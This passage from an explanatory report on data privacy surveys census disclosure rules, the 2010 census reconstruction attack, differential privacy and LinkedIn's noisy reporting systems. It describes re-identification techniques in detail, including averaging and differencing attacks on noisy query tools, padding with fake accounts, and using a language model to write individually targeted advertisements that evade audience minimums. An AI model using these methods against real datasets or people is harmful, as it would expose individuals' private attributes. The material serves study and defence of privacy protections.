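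These samples filled only about 100 cohorts a week, which allows a million possible sequences over three weeks. The 33,872 cohorts in Google's trial would allow more than a billion after two weeks. Browsers don't spread evenly over these sequences, but Berke and Calacci have good reason to call their estimates conservative. They found that a larger minimum cohort size slows the process because it reduces the number of cohorts. Adding users without raising the minimum speeds it up because it creates more cohorts.

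FLoC did better at concealing sensitive traits. Google used a form of t-closeness to block any cohort whose members visited a sensitive category of site, such as medical or religious, much more often than the general population. With t = 0.1, this removed 2.3% of cohorts. Berke and Calacci applied the same test to race and household income, and found that cohorts revealed no more about either than random groups would. This surprised them, because browsing habits in their data differed clearly between racial and income groups.

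Google cancelled FLoC at the start of 2022 and replaced it with the Topics API, which let advertisers see a few broad interests that the browser had inferred from recent browsing. The browser sometimes substituted a random topic to make tracking harder. *The Rise and Fall of Google's Privacy Sandbox* (Grib, Verna and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which researchers could still combine the topics disclosed over time to re-identify users or link their activity on different sites, with some probability of error.

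Topics was part of the Privacy Sandbox, Google's project to replace third-party cookies. In 2024 Google decided to keep the cookies, and on 17 October 2025 it announced that it would retire Topics and most of the project's other technologies. Chavez (2025), in *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies*, gave low adoption and industry feedback as the reasons and did not mention re-identification. *Longitudinal Adoption and Deprecation of the Privacy Sandbox Web APIs* (2026) also found that adoption had been limited and uneven throughout.

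The share of page loads using Topics fell from about 13% in November 2025 to 4.9% in June 2026, according to *Intent to Deprecate and Remove* (Xiao, 2025), a discussion thread that Chrome's engineers continued into 2026. That June, Xiao proposed switching Topics off gradually from Chrome 150 and removing most of its code in Chrome 152. Google's release notes for *Chrome 152* in August and *Chrome 153* in September list other parts of the Privacy Sandbox as removed or due for removal, but do not mention Topics.

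Grib and colleagues found that 75% of the popular websites they visited had persistent third-party cookies that work across sites. Such a cookie can identify a browser from its first visit, whereas a tracker would have needed several weeks to recognise most browsers by their FLoC cohorts.

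## Census disclosure rules and the rebuilding of individual records

Statistical agencies publish tables more freely than files of individual records, because a total seems to describe nobody in particular. For the 2010 census, the US Census Bureau released individual records for only a 10% sample of people, and only for areas with at least 100,000 residents. But it released tables for every census block, the smallest area it maps, including blocks with one resident. In *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (2023), Abowd, Adams and colleagues, many of whom worked at the Bureau, showed that the tables were enough to rebuild most of the individual records.

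### Small cells

Under a threshold rule, an agency withholds any table cell that counts too few people. Researchers who use data from Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older and disabled people, may not publish a cell that counts 1 to 10 people, or a percentage that would reveal such a count.

Other rules set a minimum population for places instead of a minimum count for cells. One way to de-identify medical records under HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, is to remove a fixed list of details. The publisher may keep the first three digits of a postcode only if more than 20,000 people live in the area those digits cover. The Census Bureau (2026) publishes one-year estimates from the American Community Survey, its large annual household survey, for places with at least 65,000 people, and a supplementary set for places with at least 20,000. The two survey minimums are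 mainly meant to keep the estimates accurate, because a single year's sample from a smaller place contains too few households.

Withholding a small cell is rarely enough to protect the people counted in it. Suppose a health authority follows the Medicare rule and withholds the number of patients under 65 in its northern district.

| District | Under 65 | 65 to 79 | 80 and over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
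| North | Withheld | 25 | 31 | 60 |
| South | 22 | 40 | 18 | 80 |
| Total | 26 | 65 | 49 | 140 |

Anyone can recover the missing number from its row, since 60 − 25 − 31 = 4. If the authority withholds another cell in that row, anyone can still recover the number from its column, since 26 − 22 = 4. To hide the number while still publishing the totals, the authority has to withhold four cells that form a rectangle, such as both districts' figures for patients under 65 and for those 80 and over. The missing number could then be anything from 0 to 26.

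Statisticians call withholding the extra cells complementary suppression. Here the authority withholds four of its six cells to protect four patients, and it has to repeat the check for every other table that includes the same people.

### Business totals

A minimum group size does little to protect businesses, because one company can account for nearly all of a total. Under a dominance rule, an agency withholds a total if the largest n companies contribute more than k% of it. With n = 1 and k = 75, for example, it would withhold the combined sales of five quarries if one of them made 90% of the sales.

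That version can still allow one business to estimate another's sales closely. Suppose the five quarries sell £1,000,000 of stone in total. The largest sells £500,000, the second largest £480,000 and the other three £20,000 together. No quarry dominates, but the owner of the second largest can subtract its sales from the total and learn that the largest sold at most £520,000, which is within 4% of the true figure.

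The p-percent rule deals with this case. If T is the total and x₁ and x₂ are the two largest contributions, the agency withholds the total when

T − x₁ − x₂ < (p/100) × x₁

The left side is how much the second company would overestimate the largest company's figure. With p = 10, the agency would withhold the quarries' total, because £20,000 is less than 10% of £500,000. Unlike the one-in-k guess, this rule takes into account what a well-informed member of the group already knows.

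### Swapping households

Most cells in a block-level table are small, so a threshold rule would leave little to publish. In 2010 the Census Bureau used record swapping instead. It swapped the locations of some households with those of households elsewhere, focusing on the ones that stood out, and then published block tables without withholding small cells. A reader who spotted an unusual household in a table couldn't be sure that it lived there.

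Swapping changed few records overall. Abowd and colleagues compared the swapped file with the original responses on block, sex, age band, race and ethnicity, and found that 96.4% of records matched. In blocks with fewer than ten people, 74% matched.

### Why enough totals reveal a database

In 2003 Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that answering too many questions too accurately from a database reveals nearly all of its contents. They considered a database that holds one yes-or-no fact about each of n people and answers questions such as "How many people in this group have the trait?" to within E of the true count.

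Suppose an attacker has an answer, accurate to within E, for how many people in every possible group have a certain trait. The attacker goes through every possible version of the database and discards any version that disagrees with some answer by more than E. The true database is never discarded, and any other version that remains must be close to it. For the group of people who have the trait in reality but not in a remaining version, the true count is the group's full size and that version's count is zero. Both counts are within E of the same answer, so the group has at most 2E people. The same limit applies to people who have the trait only in the remaining version, so that version is wrong about at most 4E people in total. With 1,000 people and answers accurate to within 10, the attacker gets at least 960 right.

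Dinur and Nissim also showed that an attacker can rebuild records without asking about every possible group, which would be infeasible even in a database of 1,000 people. For a database of n people, a number of random questions modestly larger than n is enough, provided the errors in the answers are well below the square root of n, which is about 32 for 1,000 people. A random group contains about half the database, so a minimum group size would not block these questions. To prevent the attack, an agency has to publish fewer answers or make them less accurate.

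### Rebuilding a block of five people

In 2018 Simson Garfinkel, John Abowd and Christian Martindale used an invented census block to explain how reconstruction works. The block described here is also invented, and its residents include two men. The agency publishes figures only for groups of at least three people, so it withholds the figures for the men.

| Group | People | Median age | Mean age |
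|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 5 | 30 | 35 |
| Women and girls | 3 | 30 | 32 |
| Men and boys | 2 | Withheld | Withheld |
| Married people | 3 | 55 | 49 |

The three female residents' ages add up to 96, and the middle one is 30, so the other two add up to 66. The younger can be anything from 0 to 30, which leaves 31 possibilities. All five ages add up to 175, so the two male residents' ages add up to 79. For the overall median to be 30, one of them must be 30 or younger, which again leaves 31 possibilities. That makes 31 × 31, or 961, possible combinations of ages for the block.

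The row for married people eliminates nearly all of them. One married person is 55, and the other two have ages that add up to 92. Only two sets of residents fit:

- Female residents aged 4, 30 and 62, and male residents aged 24 and 55
- Female residents aged 11, 30 and 55, and male residents aged 17 and 62

If the agency also publishes the number of residents aged 18 or over, which is four, only the first set remains. An outsider would then know everyone's age, sex and marital status, although every published figure covered at least three people.

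### The 2010 census experiment

The 2010 census produced more than 150 billion published statistics, or nearly 500 for each of the 309 million people it counted. Abowd and colleagues used 34 sets of tables. Most gave the number of people in each block by various combinations of sex, age band, race and ethnicity. The rest gave exact ages for census tracts, which are made up of many blocks. The researchers turned each published number into an equation and used commercial software to find a set of records that satisfied all the equations.

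Individual records for some census blocks can be rebuilt without software. One block in Yankton, South Dakota, had a single resident, and three tables are enough to describe that person as a white, non-Hispanic man aged 25 to 29. A block in Jefferson County, Alabama, had 16 residents, and only one combination of the residents' sexes, age bands, races and ethnicities fits its tables.

For each block, the researchers also calculated the largest share of records that could differ between any two solutions. That share was zero for 70% of inhabited blocks, which were home to 97 million people. Across the country, no other solution could differ from theirs in more than 20.1% of records. An outsider can do this calculation with public tables alone, and so can tell which blocks have only one solution. When the researchers left out two of the 34 sets of tables, both about race, the number of people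 in blocks with a single solution fell by 14 million, to 83 million.

The rebuilt records matched the original responses 91.9% of the time when ages were compared in bands, such as 30 to 34, but only 46.6% of the time when exact ages had to match.

The researchers needed a list of people's names, addresses, sexes and birth dates to put names to the rebuilt records. They tried one list from commercial databases bought between 2009 and 2011, and another from the census, to represent an attacker with very accurate information. They matched each list to the rebuilt records by block, sex and age, then copied the race and ethnicity from each matching record to the named person. Finally, they checked the results against the confidential responses.

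| Attacker's list | People matched | Race and ethnicity correct | Share correct | Share correct by guessing the block's most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | 166.1 million | 68.5 million | 41.2% | 45.9% |
| Taken from the census | 267.8 million | 208.5 million | 77.9% | 76.6% |

The Bureau first released results of this kind in 2019. These are from the latest version, which the *Harvard Data Science Review* has accepted.

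### Reconstruction and guesswork

The last column of the table supports the best-known criticism of the experiment. In 2022 the demographers Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper argued that most of the Bureau's matches would have happened by chance, and compared the experiment to a clinical trial without a control group. An attacker with the commercial list would have done better to ignore the rebuilt records and assume that everyone had the most common race and ethnicity in their block.

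Abowd and colleagues accept that the overall rates are similar but argue that they measure the wrong thing. A breach of confidentiality occurs when someone's own answer makes an inference about them possible. In Lincoln County, West Virginia, 96.7% of residents identified only as white in 2020, so anyone can guess a resident's race with confidence. That guess doesn't breach anyone's confidentiality, because it would be just as good if the resident had never answered the census.

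The analysis therefore focused on the people for whom guessing works worst: those who lived in blocks with only one solution, were the only person of their sex and age band in the block, and differed from the block's most common race and ethnicity. Using the commercial list, the attacker matched 587,000 of them, and 95.4% of those matches were correct. Guessing the most common answer was correct for 3.3%, and guessing at random in proportion to the block's population was correct for 20.9%.

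This convincingly answers the claim that reconstruction is only guesswork, but it concerns far fewer people than the headline totals. The 3.4 million vulnerable people in the paper's abstract are the whole group when the attacker uses the list taken from the census. The attacker matched 2.4 million of them and was right about 2.3 million of those matches.

In *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, Muralidhar (2022) raised a different objection, that the Bureau had found only one of a practically infinite number of sets of records that fit the tables, and that each set would give people different identities. Muralidhar and Josep Domingo-Ferrer developed the argument further in 2023.

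Calculating how much the solutions can differ answers most of Muralidhar's objection. A huge number of solutions gives little protection if they agree about nearly everyone, and for 97 million people there is only one solution. However, that result is for age bands. Many solutions remain for exact ages, so the objection still has force there.

Travis Dick, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues showed in *PNAS* in 2023 that an attacker can also learn from a reconstruction that has multiple solutions. They ran a randomised reconstruction many times and ranked the candidate records by how often each appeared. The top-ranked records were far more likely to be real than records predicted from general knowledge of the population. In the invented block of five, both solutions include a married woman of 30, so an outsider could be sure that she lives there before seeing the number of adults.

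The experiment tested only race and ethnicity, which a neighbour can often guess by looking. Abowd and colleagues argue that the same approach could reveal whether someone was in a same-sex marriage, had an adopted child, or had more people living with them than their lease allowed. They did not test this, but it is plausible because the census also published tables about households.

### The 2020 census

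For 2020 the Bureau replaced swapping with a system based on differential privacy, which adds measured amounts of random noise to the statistics. John Abowd, then the Bureau's chief scientist, led the change, so he had a stake in the experiment that justified it. According to Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026), officials said faster computers and wider access to voter lists and commercial data had made people easier to re-identify.

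Abowd and colleagues tested the new system by applying it to the 2010 responses and repeating their attack. They also tested swapping 5% and 50% of households. The last column below shows the results for the vulnerable group when the attack used the commercial list.

| Protection | Rebuilt records that match an original | The same, in blocks of fewer than 10 people | Attacker correct about vulnerable people |
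|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping as used in 2010 | 91.9% | 74.0% | 95.4% |
| Swapping 5% of households | 91.1% | 94.9% | 98.2% |
| Swapping 50% of households | 62.6% | 53.0% | 76.4% |
| The 2020 system | 36.6% | 8.0% | 21.7% |

Even after the researchers moved half of all households, the attacker was right about three in four vulnerable people. With the 2020 system, the attacker did about as well as someone guessing in proportion to the block's population.

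The table also shows that this protection makes the data less useful. Only 8% of the records for the smallest blocks matched a real resident, so a planner can learn very little from any one of those blocks. Larger areas are less affected, and in blocks of at least 1,000 people, 76% of the records matched. The Bureau added no noise to the state totals that determine how many seats each state has in Congress.

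Early tests alarmed many people who use census data, especially those who draw voting districts. Christopher Kenny and colleagues concluded in 2021 that the noise would make it harder to draw districts with equal populations. In 2022, Miranda Christ and colleagues found the system about as suitable for redistricting as swapping, and better at protecting minority groups. Alabama sued to block the system but eventually dropped the case, and states drew their districts using the noisy data.

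### The 2030 census

On 4 June 2026 the Commerce Department, which oversees the Bureau, barred the Bureau from adding noise to its statistics. The order, *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), makes coarsening the preferred protection. Coarsening means publishing less detail, for example by rounding numbers or merging categories. The Bureau may withhold figures only as a last resort, when the law prohibits coarsening or coarsening would make a product substantially less accurate or usable.

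The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) interprets the ban as covering record swapping and synthetic data as well as the 2020 system, so the Bureau can't go back to what it did in 2010. It can still round its figures, but a rounded total confines the true number to a known range, which an attacker can use as a constraint. Most of the protection will have to come from publishing fewer figures.

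The Commerce Department argues that noise made the statistics less accurate and damaged public confidence in them. A spokesperson told NPR that the Department had used noise indiscriminately, even where no law required it, but did not respond when asked for examples. The complaint about accuracy is fair for the smallest blocks, but coarsening would solve it largely by not publishing figures for those blocks.

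Abowd told NPR that the Bureau would have to redesign its redistricting data completely, and that most political mapmakers would probably find the result unusable. Beth Jarosz of the Association of Public Data Users warned that the Bureau might no longer be able to publish data for counties with only a couple of hundred people. The association's *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products" (DAO 216-26)* (2026) predicts less privacy, less usable data, or both. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026) calls the order highly unusual because it overrides the agencies' technical expertise, and notes that it took effect immediately, with no opportunity for public comment.

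Some statistics may lose less detail. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which the order also covers, was about to add noise to its data on companies but switched to aggregation and rounding. It says its updated method lets it publish more data while still protecting companies. The order changes little for most of the Census Bureau's economic indicators, because the bureau already protects them by withholding cells.

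The American Community Survey has been harder to adapt. On 4 August the Bureau indefinitely delayed the survey's one-year estimates, and The Census Project (2026), a coalition of data users, blamed the delay directly on the order. The Bureau later scheduled the estimates for 29 October. In a statement on 4 December, it gave January 2027 as the target for the five-year estimates, which cover much smaller places. The Bureau expects to finish moving the survey to permitted methods by 2029.

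As of December 2026, the Census Bureau has not decided how it will protect individual records in the 2030 census. It has marked its earlier research plan, *Announcing the 2030 Census Disclosure Avoidance Research Program*, as out of date, and plans to release sample data for public comment in mid-2027. A new presidential administration could revoke the order before the count, but by then the Bureau will have spent years designing and testing a census without added noise.

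## Differential privacy as a replacement for a fixed minimum

The noise the Census Bureau added in 2020 provided differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the probability of any output. Other organisations have combined noise with a minimum group size without limiting how much their answers could reveal in total. Researchers have shown that anyone who asks enough questions can learn what this kind of noise was meant to hide.

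### Averaging away bounded noise

The Australian Bureau of Statistics' online tool TableBuilder lets people make their own tables from census data. It returns zero for very small counts and changes every other count by a random amount within a fixed range, such as two either way. People can't average out the noise by repeating a question, because the tool adds the same noise whenever a question covers the same people.

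Asghar and Kaafar (2019), in *Averaging Attacks on Bounded Noise-based Disclosure Control Algorithms*, found a way to get fresh noise on the same count. Suppose someone wants the exact population of a suburb. They split its age bands into two groups, ask for the size of each group, and add the answers. Then they split the bands differently and ask again. The true total stays the same, but each group contains a different set of people, so each answer has new noise. Twelve age bands can be split into two groups in 2,047 ways, and the average of the totals soon approaches the true population.

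To find a count that the tool reports as zero, they work out one total that includes the small category and one that leaves it out, then subtract. Every question covers a large group, so the minimum never applies.

Asghar and Kaafar tested this on invented data, using the tool's algorithm but not the live census tool. With noise of up to two, the attack used 400 questions per category to recover all 107 counts in a column, including six that the algorithm had hidden because they were too small. With 100 questions per category, it recovered 104. Wider noise only slowed the attack. With noise of up to five and 500 questions per age, it recovered the exact number of people at 93% of the ages in a US census file.

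Asghar and Kaafar calculated that noise can resist averaging only if it grows with the square root of the number of questions, so 100 times as many questions need ten times as much noise. The bureau told them it would cap the number of questions per user, monitor usage, and give unregistered users only broad figures. They welcomed the tighter controls on access, but pointed out that it is unclear how many questions are safe when the noise stays the same size.

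### Noise that gives the answer away

Diffix, which the German company Aircloak developed with the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems, was a more ambitious attempt to allow unlimited questions. It withheld counts for groups smaller than about four people, and varied the exact cutoff so that a withheld count would reveal less. It also added noise that depended on the wording of the question and the people the question covered.

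Gadotti, Houssiau and colleagues (2018), in *When the Signal is in the Noise*, used the second kind of noise to learn private facts about people. Suppose an attacker wants to know whether Bob has HIV, and knows enough about him to describe him uniquely. The attacker leaves one attribute, such as Bob's postcode, out of the description and asks how many people without HIV fit the rest. The attacker then asks the same question but excludes anyone who shares that attribute with Bob. Only Bob could be in the first group and not the second.

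If Bob has HIV, he is in neither group, so the two groups are identical and most of the noise cancels when the attacker subtracts one answer from the other. If he doesn't have HIV, the groups differ and so does their noise. The attacker repeats the pair of questions with redundant conditions, such as "not aged 15" in a question about 37-year-olds, which change the noise but not the people in either group. The attacker can then tell that Bob has HIV if the difference between the answers stays nearly constant, or that he doesn't if it varies widely.

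Across four datasets, the attack correctly inferred the secret attribute of 87% to 97% of people. A version that needed at most 32 questions per person could be used on 55% of people and was correct for 92% of those, so a limit on questions would have had to be very strict to stop it. The attacker needed to know a lot about each target, up to 40 attributes in one dataset, although six were usually enough in another. Gadotti and colleagues tested the attack on their own implementation of Diffix's published design, not on Aircloak's product.

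Aircloak responded to an earlier version of the attack by saying that real data rarely met the conditions the attack required. Gadotti and colleagues then developed the stronger version, which itself checks whether the data meets those conditions.

Diffix's developers published a much simpler design in *Diffix Elm* (Francis, Probst-Eide and colleagues, 2022). It removed most of the query language, including the conditions that Gadotti and colleagues had used. Untrusted users can group numbers only into ranges of set widths, such as 1, 2, 5 or 10, because someone who could adjust the widths slightly could average out part of the noise.

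The developers tested the new design against every attack they knew of. They counted protection as very strong if an attacker's guesses about a rare attribute were right less than about half the time, or if the attacker could make a confident guess about fewer than one person in 100,000. With suitable settings, the design met this standard against every attack but one. That attack can expose someone who contributes far more records than almost everyone else, so the developers recommend checking for such people and removing them from the data.

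Francis and colleagues describe Diffix Elm as somewhat stronger than k-anonymity but weaker than differential privacy with a small epsilon. In return, it gives more accurate answers and doesn't limit how many it gives. Their tests are thorough but can cover only known attacks, whereas differential privacy's guarantee also covers attacks that haven't been invented yet.

### What differential privacy guarantees

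Take two databases, D and D′, that are identical except that one of them includes a particular person's data and the other does not. A system satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[output from D is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[output from D′ is in S]

Either database can be D, so the limit applies whether the person's data makes an output more or less likely. At ε = 0, the output is equally likely with or without their data and so reveals nothing about them. At ε = 0.1, their data can make an output at most about 11% more likely, and at ε = 1, at most about 2.7 times as likely.

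The guarantee holds even against someone who knows everything else in the database. Suppose the manager at the hypothetical employer knows which of Beth's nine colleagues use the debt-advice service, and thinks there is a 40% chance that Beth does. One noisy count of users, released with ε = 0.5, can multiply or divide the odds by at most e^0.5, or about 1.65. The manager's estimate can therefore rise no higher than 52% and fall no lower than 29%.

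The usual way to achieve this for a count is to add noise from the Laplace distribution. The amount depends on the sensitivity Δ, the most that one person can change the true answer. For a count of people, Δ is 1. The probability density of the noise z is

(ε / 2Δ) × e^(−ε|z|/Δ)

Adding one person to a count shifts this curve by one. This changes the curve's height at any point by a factor of at most e^ε, which is the limit the definition sets. The noise has a standard deviation of √2 × Δ/ε, or about 2.8 for a count with ε = 0.5.

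### Subtracting two noisy counts

The manager previously exposed Beth by learning that seven of the ten staff used the service, but only six of the nine other than Beth. Suppose the system now adds independent Laplace noise to each count with ε = 0.5. The noise in each answer has a variance of 8. Variances of independent noise add, so the difference between the two answers has a variance of 16 and a standard deviation of 4. The manager is looking for a difference of one, but the answers might be nine and four, or five and eight.

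If the system adds fresh noise to each answer, the manager can repeat both questions and average the differences. The table covers the case where Beth is equally likely to use the service or not, and the manager guesses that she does if the average difference is more than a half.

| Times the manager asks both questions | Standard deviation of the average | Chance of guessing right | Total ε |
|---|---|---|---|
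| 1 | 4 | 56% | 1 |
| 16 | 1 | 69% | 16 |
| 64 | 0.5 | 84% | 64 |
| 400 | 0.2 | 99% | 400 |

Averaging works here just as it did against TableBuilder, but the system can use the last column to track how much protection it has given up and stop answering before it gives up too much.

### From minimum to budget

The last column follows from the basic composition theorem. If a system gives answers with privacy losses of ε₁, ε₂, … εₘ, the answers together satisfy differential privacy with a loss of ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₘ. This is true even if the user chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers. The operator sets a privacy budget, which is the total loss it will allow, and the system refuses further questions once the user's answers reach that total.

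A minimum group size applies to each group separately, but the manager's two groups were both large, and the harm came from comparing them. With a privacy budget, the system doesn't need to track how the questions overlap or refuse questions about small groups. If the manager asks how many people called Joan use the service, the system can add its usual noise and answer "three" or "minus two", which reveals very little about Joan. It refuses only when the budget has run out, so its refusals don't reveal who is in a group.

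Differential privacy also protects against attackers who pad a group with fake accounts. In *PriPeARL*, a paper on LinkedIn's advertising reports, Kenthapadi and Tran (2018) explain that an attacker can get past a minimum of k by using k − 1 fake accounts that match the target to click on an advertisement. If the report then shows k clicks, the target clicked too. Fake accounts give no such advantage against differential privacy, which already assumes that the attacker may know everyone else's data.

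A database that limits total privacy loss must eventually stop answering or make each answer noisier. More precise accounting of the loss allows more answers within the same limit. Under the basic theorem, 1,000 counts with ε = 0.01 each have a total loss of 10. The tighter bound that LinkedIn's engineers use gives a total of about 1.7, but allows a one-in-a-million chance that the guarantee fails. This total grows roughly with the square root of the number of answers, which agrees with Asghar and Kaafar's calculation.

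The guarantee weakens for groups. If a system limits the privacy loss for one person to ε, the limit for m people together is mε, because each person's data can multiply the probability of an output by up to e^ε. At ε = 0.1, a couple's data can make an output at most 22% more likely, while the data of a 15-person business can make it up to 4.5 times as likely, and that of a village of 100 up to about 22,000 times. Statistics would be useless if they concealed facts about large groups, but an operator that wants to protect a small community as well as its individual members needs a smaller ε.

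### Thresholds for rare categories

Differential privacy still needs a threshold when a system must decide which categories to show. If the system has a complete list of job titles, it can publish a noisy count for each one, including titles that nobody holds. It may have no such list for the articles people read or the phrases they search for. If only one person has read an article about bankruptcy, the article can appear in the results only if that person's data is included. Adding noise to the count doesn't solve this, because ε-differential privacy lets one person's data raise the probability of a result by at most a factor of e^ε, and the probability without that person's data is zero.

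A slightly weaker definition, (ε, δ)-differential privacy, allows for a small probability δ:

Pr[output from D is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[output from D′ is in S] + δ

The system can then add noise to each article's count and show the article only if the noisy count exceeds a threshold T. In the simplest case, where each person has read only one article, an article with a single reader appears with probability

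½ × e^(−ε(T − 1))

Setting this equal to δ gives T = 1 + ln(1/(2δ))/ε. If δ is one in a million, the threshold is about 14 for ε = 1 and about 132 for ε = 0.1. This number follows from the guarantee, unlike the minimums of five or eleven that some data custodians use by convention. The threshold applies to the noisy count, so an article with 12 readers might appear while one with 16 does not.

Attackers can still pad an article's count with fake readers. But the noise hides the one reader the target would add, and the article may appear whether or not the target has read it.

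LinkedIn's advertising reports used a threshold for a different reason. Kenthapadi and Tran explain that LinkedIn hid small counts because the added noise made them too unreliable to draw conclusions from. The reports covered standard lists of job titles, companies and regions, so showing that a title existed revealed nothing private. LinkedIn applied the threshold after adding the noise, so the threshold could not weaken the differential privacy guarantee.

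### LinkedIn's two systems

The advertising reports show an advertiser which kinds of people saw or clicked on an advertisement. Kenthapadi and Tran give the example of a campaign aimed at senior directors in the United States who studied at Cornell. Several thousand members might match, but only one of them might work at a particular company, so an exact breakdown of clicks by company would reveal whether that person had clicked.

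LinkedIn added Laplace noise to these breakdowns and reused the same noise when an advertiser repeated a query. It also restricted how the system combined time periods, because an advertiser could otherwise have split a month in many ways and averaged the totals to reduce the noise. In tests on data from December 2017 with ε = 1, about 95% of the counts of people shown an advertisement were within two of the true value. But the median count was one or two, so for many categories the noise was as large as the count itself.

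The formal guarantee was weak. One click could affect figures for six attributes, such as job title and company, over three lengths of time and at two levels of an advertiser's account. At ε = 1 per figure, the worst-case total ε is 6 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 36. Someone who knew everyone else's clicks and could average all 36 figures could guess whether the target had clicked with roughly 98% accuracy. Kenthapadi and Tran acknowledge that such a bound may not be meaningful in practice. The guarantee also covers only a single action, so a member who clicks on many advertisements has less protection.

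A later system covers all of a member's data. Rogers, Subramaniam and colleagues (2020), in *LinkedIn's Audience Engagements API*, describe a service that shows marketers which articles a chosen audience reads. They rejected a minimum group size because it would not prevent differencing.

The service uses (ε, δ)-differential privacy with a noisy threshold because it can't check every article in a large database for each question. A member may have read any number of articles, so the service limits the privacy loss by returning only the most popular ones. It deducts from each marketer's privacy budget for the results they receive and stops answering when the budget runs out.

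However, the budget renews at regular intervals. Rogers and colleagues consider this acceptable if the service replaces its data about as often, so that a member's data doesn't stay the same. That works for a single article but less well for a habit, because someone who reads about the same illness every month appears in every new set of data. In the worst case, twelve monthly budgets of ε = 1 add up to ε = 12 over a year.

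The service also gives each marketer a separate privacy budget, on the assumption that marketers do not collude. Ten marketers who pool their answers have ten times the budget of one. Rogers and colleagues suggest that marketers at the same company could share a budget, but this would not stop an attacker who opened accounts under several company names.

### Messages and population patterns

Differential privacy limits what an output reveals, so it does not affect who receives an advertisement. LinkedIn had been adding noise to its advertising reports for more than a year by 2018, but Merino and colleagues could still deliver advertisements to single members in 2023.

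Noise can also fail to protect individuals when a system doesn't enforce a minimum audience size. In the 2018 system, LinkedIn added noise to the demographic breakdowns but reported the total number of clicks exactly, because advertisers could count visits to their own websites anyway. If an audience contains only one person, the exact total reveals whether that person clicked.

Differential privacy also does not prevent someone from applying a general pattern to an individual. Suppose the York office grows to 500 people, and 490 of them use the debt-advice service. A noisy count with ε = 0.5 would usually be within a few people of 490, so the manager would learn that about 98% of the office use the service and conclude that Joan almost certainly does. If Joan had asked the employer to delete her record, the true figures would have been 489 out of 499, and the manager would have reached the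 same conclusion.

Gadotti and colleagues note that experts disagree about whether this kind of inference is a privacy attack at all. Under differential privacy, it counts as ordinary learning from statistics because Joan's own data made almost no difference, though that may not reassure Joan. An employer that wants to prevent the inference has to withhold the pattern, since a smaller ε would hide the pattern only by making the figures useless.

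### Checking a claimed guarantee

A system described as differentially private can still have a programming error that leaks information. Auditors can use the definition to test for this. The auditor tosses a coin to decide whether to include a test record, runs the system, and tries to guess from the output whether the record was there. If the system satisfies ε-differential privacy, the auditor can be right at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε) of the time, which is 73% for ε = 1. Guessing right clearly more often than that over many runs shows that the system does not satisfy ε-differential privacy. A lower score doesn't show that it does, since a different test might still find a problem.

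Running a large system thousands of times takes a lot of computing, particularly if each run means training a machine-learning model. In 2023, Thomas Steinke, Milad Nasr and Matthew Jagielski showed how to audit a model after training it only once. They include or leave out each of many test records at random, then guess which ones were included and count how many guesses are correct.

Audits are less useful when a system's stated privacy loss is large. At ε = 36, the limit on correct guesses is so close to 100% that an auditor could identify the test record every time without contradicting the claim.

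## Individual messages sent to a large audience

A sender can meet a minimum group size and still single people out by sending each member of the group a different message. Suppose a platform requires at least 25,000 matched users, and a lender uploads a customer list that matches exactly that many. A language model then reads each customer's record and writes an advertisement for that customer alone. One person reads about combining debts after a divorce, and another about borrowing against a house they have just inherited. Because the lender adds no filters or exclusions, the audience stays at 25,000 real people from upload to delivery, and the campaign meets the minimum however the platform counts them.

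A copywriter who spent five minutes on each message would need about 2,080 hours, or roughly a working year, to write 25,000 messages. Using a language model removes most of that labour.

A lender that cares about only one customer can send the other 24,999 a bland offer. Those 24,999 people serve the same purpose as padding, although they are active users who do receive an advertisement. Individual messages also make abuse harder to notice, because only one person sees a false claim written for them, whereas any of the 25,000 might report a false claim sent to everyone.

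### The person, the moment and the words

The lender's campaign involves three choices, and a minimum audience size limits only the first.

| Choice | In the lender's campaign | Limited by a minimum audience size? |
|---|---|---|
| The person | Who is on the list | Yes, the lender must include at least 25,000 people |
| The moment | Showing the advertisement while someone is asking about an overdue bill | No |
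| The words | Mentioning that person's divorce | No |

ChatGPT's advertising system already decides separately for each user when to show an advertisement. Advertisers can attach "context hints" to a group of advertisements, describing what they offer, whom it helps or when it may be useful. OpenAI's *Create Ad Groups for ChatGPT Ads* gives the example of a cushioned running shoe for beginners training for their first 5K. The hints are not targeting rules and do not guarantee that an advertisement will appear in a particular conversation. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, the system also considers the conversation, the text of the advertisement and the page it links to. If the user has left personalisation on, it adds signals from their wider use of ChatGPT. If personalisation is off, advertisements depend only on the current conversation, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI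 ChatGPT Ads Go Live With User Ad Controls*.

Cox tried the hints by running two advertisements warning that OpenAI hires people to read users' chats. The hints described people discussing privacy or asking about current technology and AI.

The wording of the advertisements is less tailored to the individual than their timing. Advertisers write their advertisements in advance and do not seem able to assign one to a particular person on a list. OpenAI's *Creating ads for ChatGPT Ads* recommends many titles and descriptions for each product, each with a different angle, to give the system more chances to find a relevant one. Segwise, an advertising software company, says that since 30 October 2026 OpenAI has also rewritten, translated and resized advertisements unless the advertiser opts out. It is unclear whether OpenAI rewrites an advertisement once or separately for each viewer.

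Matching advertisements to conversations can also disclose information about the people who click. OpenAI does not show advertisers anyone's conversations, but it lets them put a different tracking tag on each advertisement's link. OpenAI suggests that a plumber create separate groups of advertisements for emergency repairs and preventive maintenance. Someone who arrives through an emergency repair link probably has a leak, and if they then enter their name, the plumber can connect it to the leak. This is harmless for plumbing, but Korolova's advertisement for marriage counselling would have worked the same way. When the advertisements launched, The Decoder's *ChatGPT now shows ads to free and Go users* reported that OpenAI would not place them near sensitive topics such as health or politics, which should prevent some of the worst cases.

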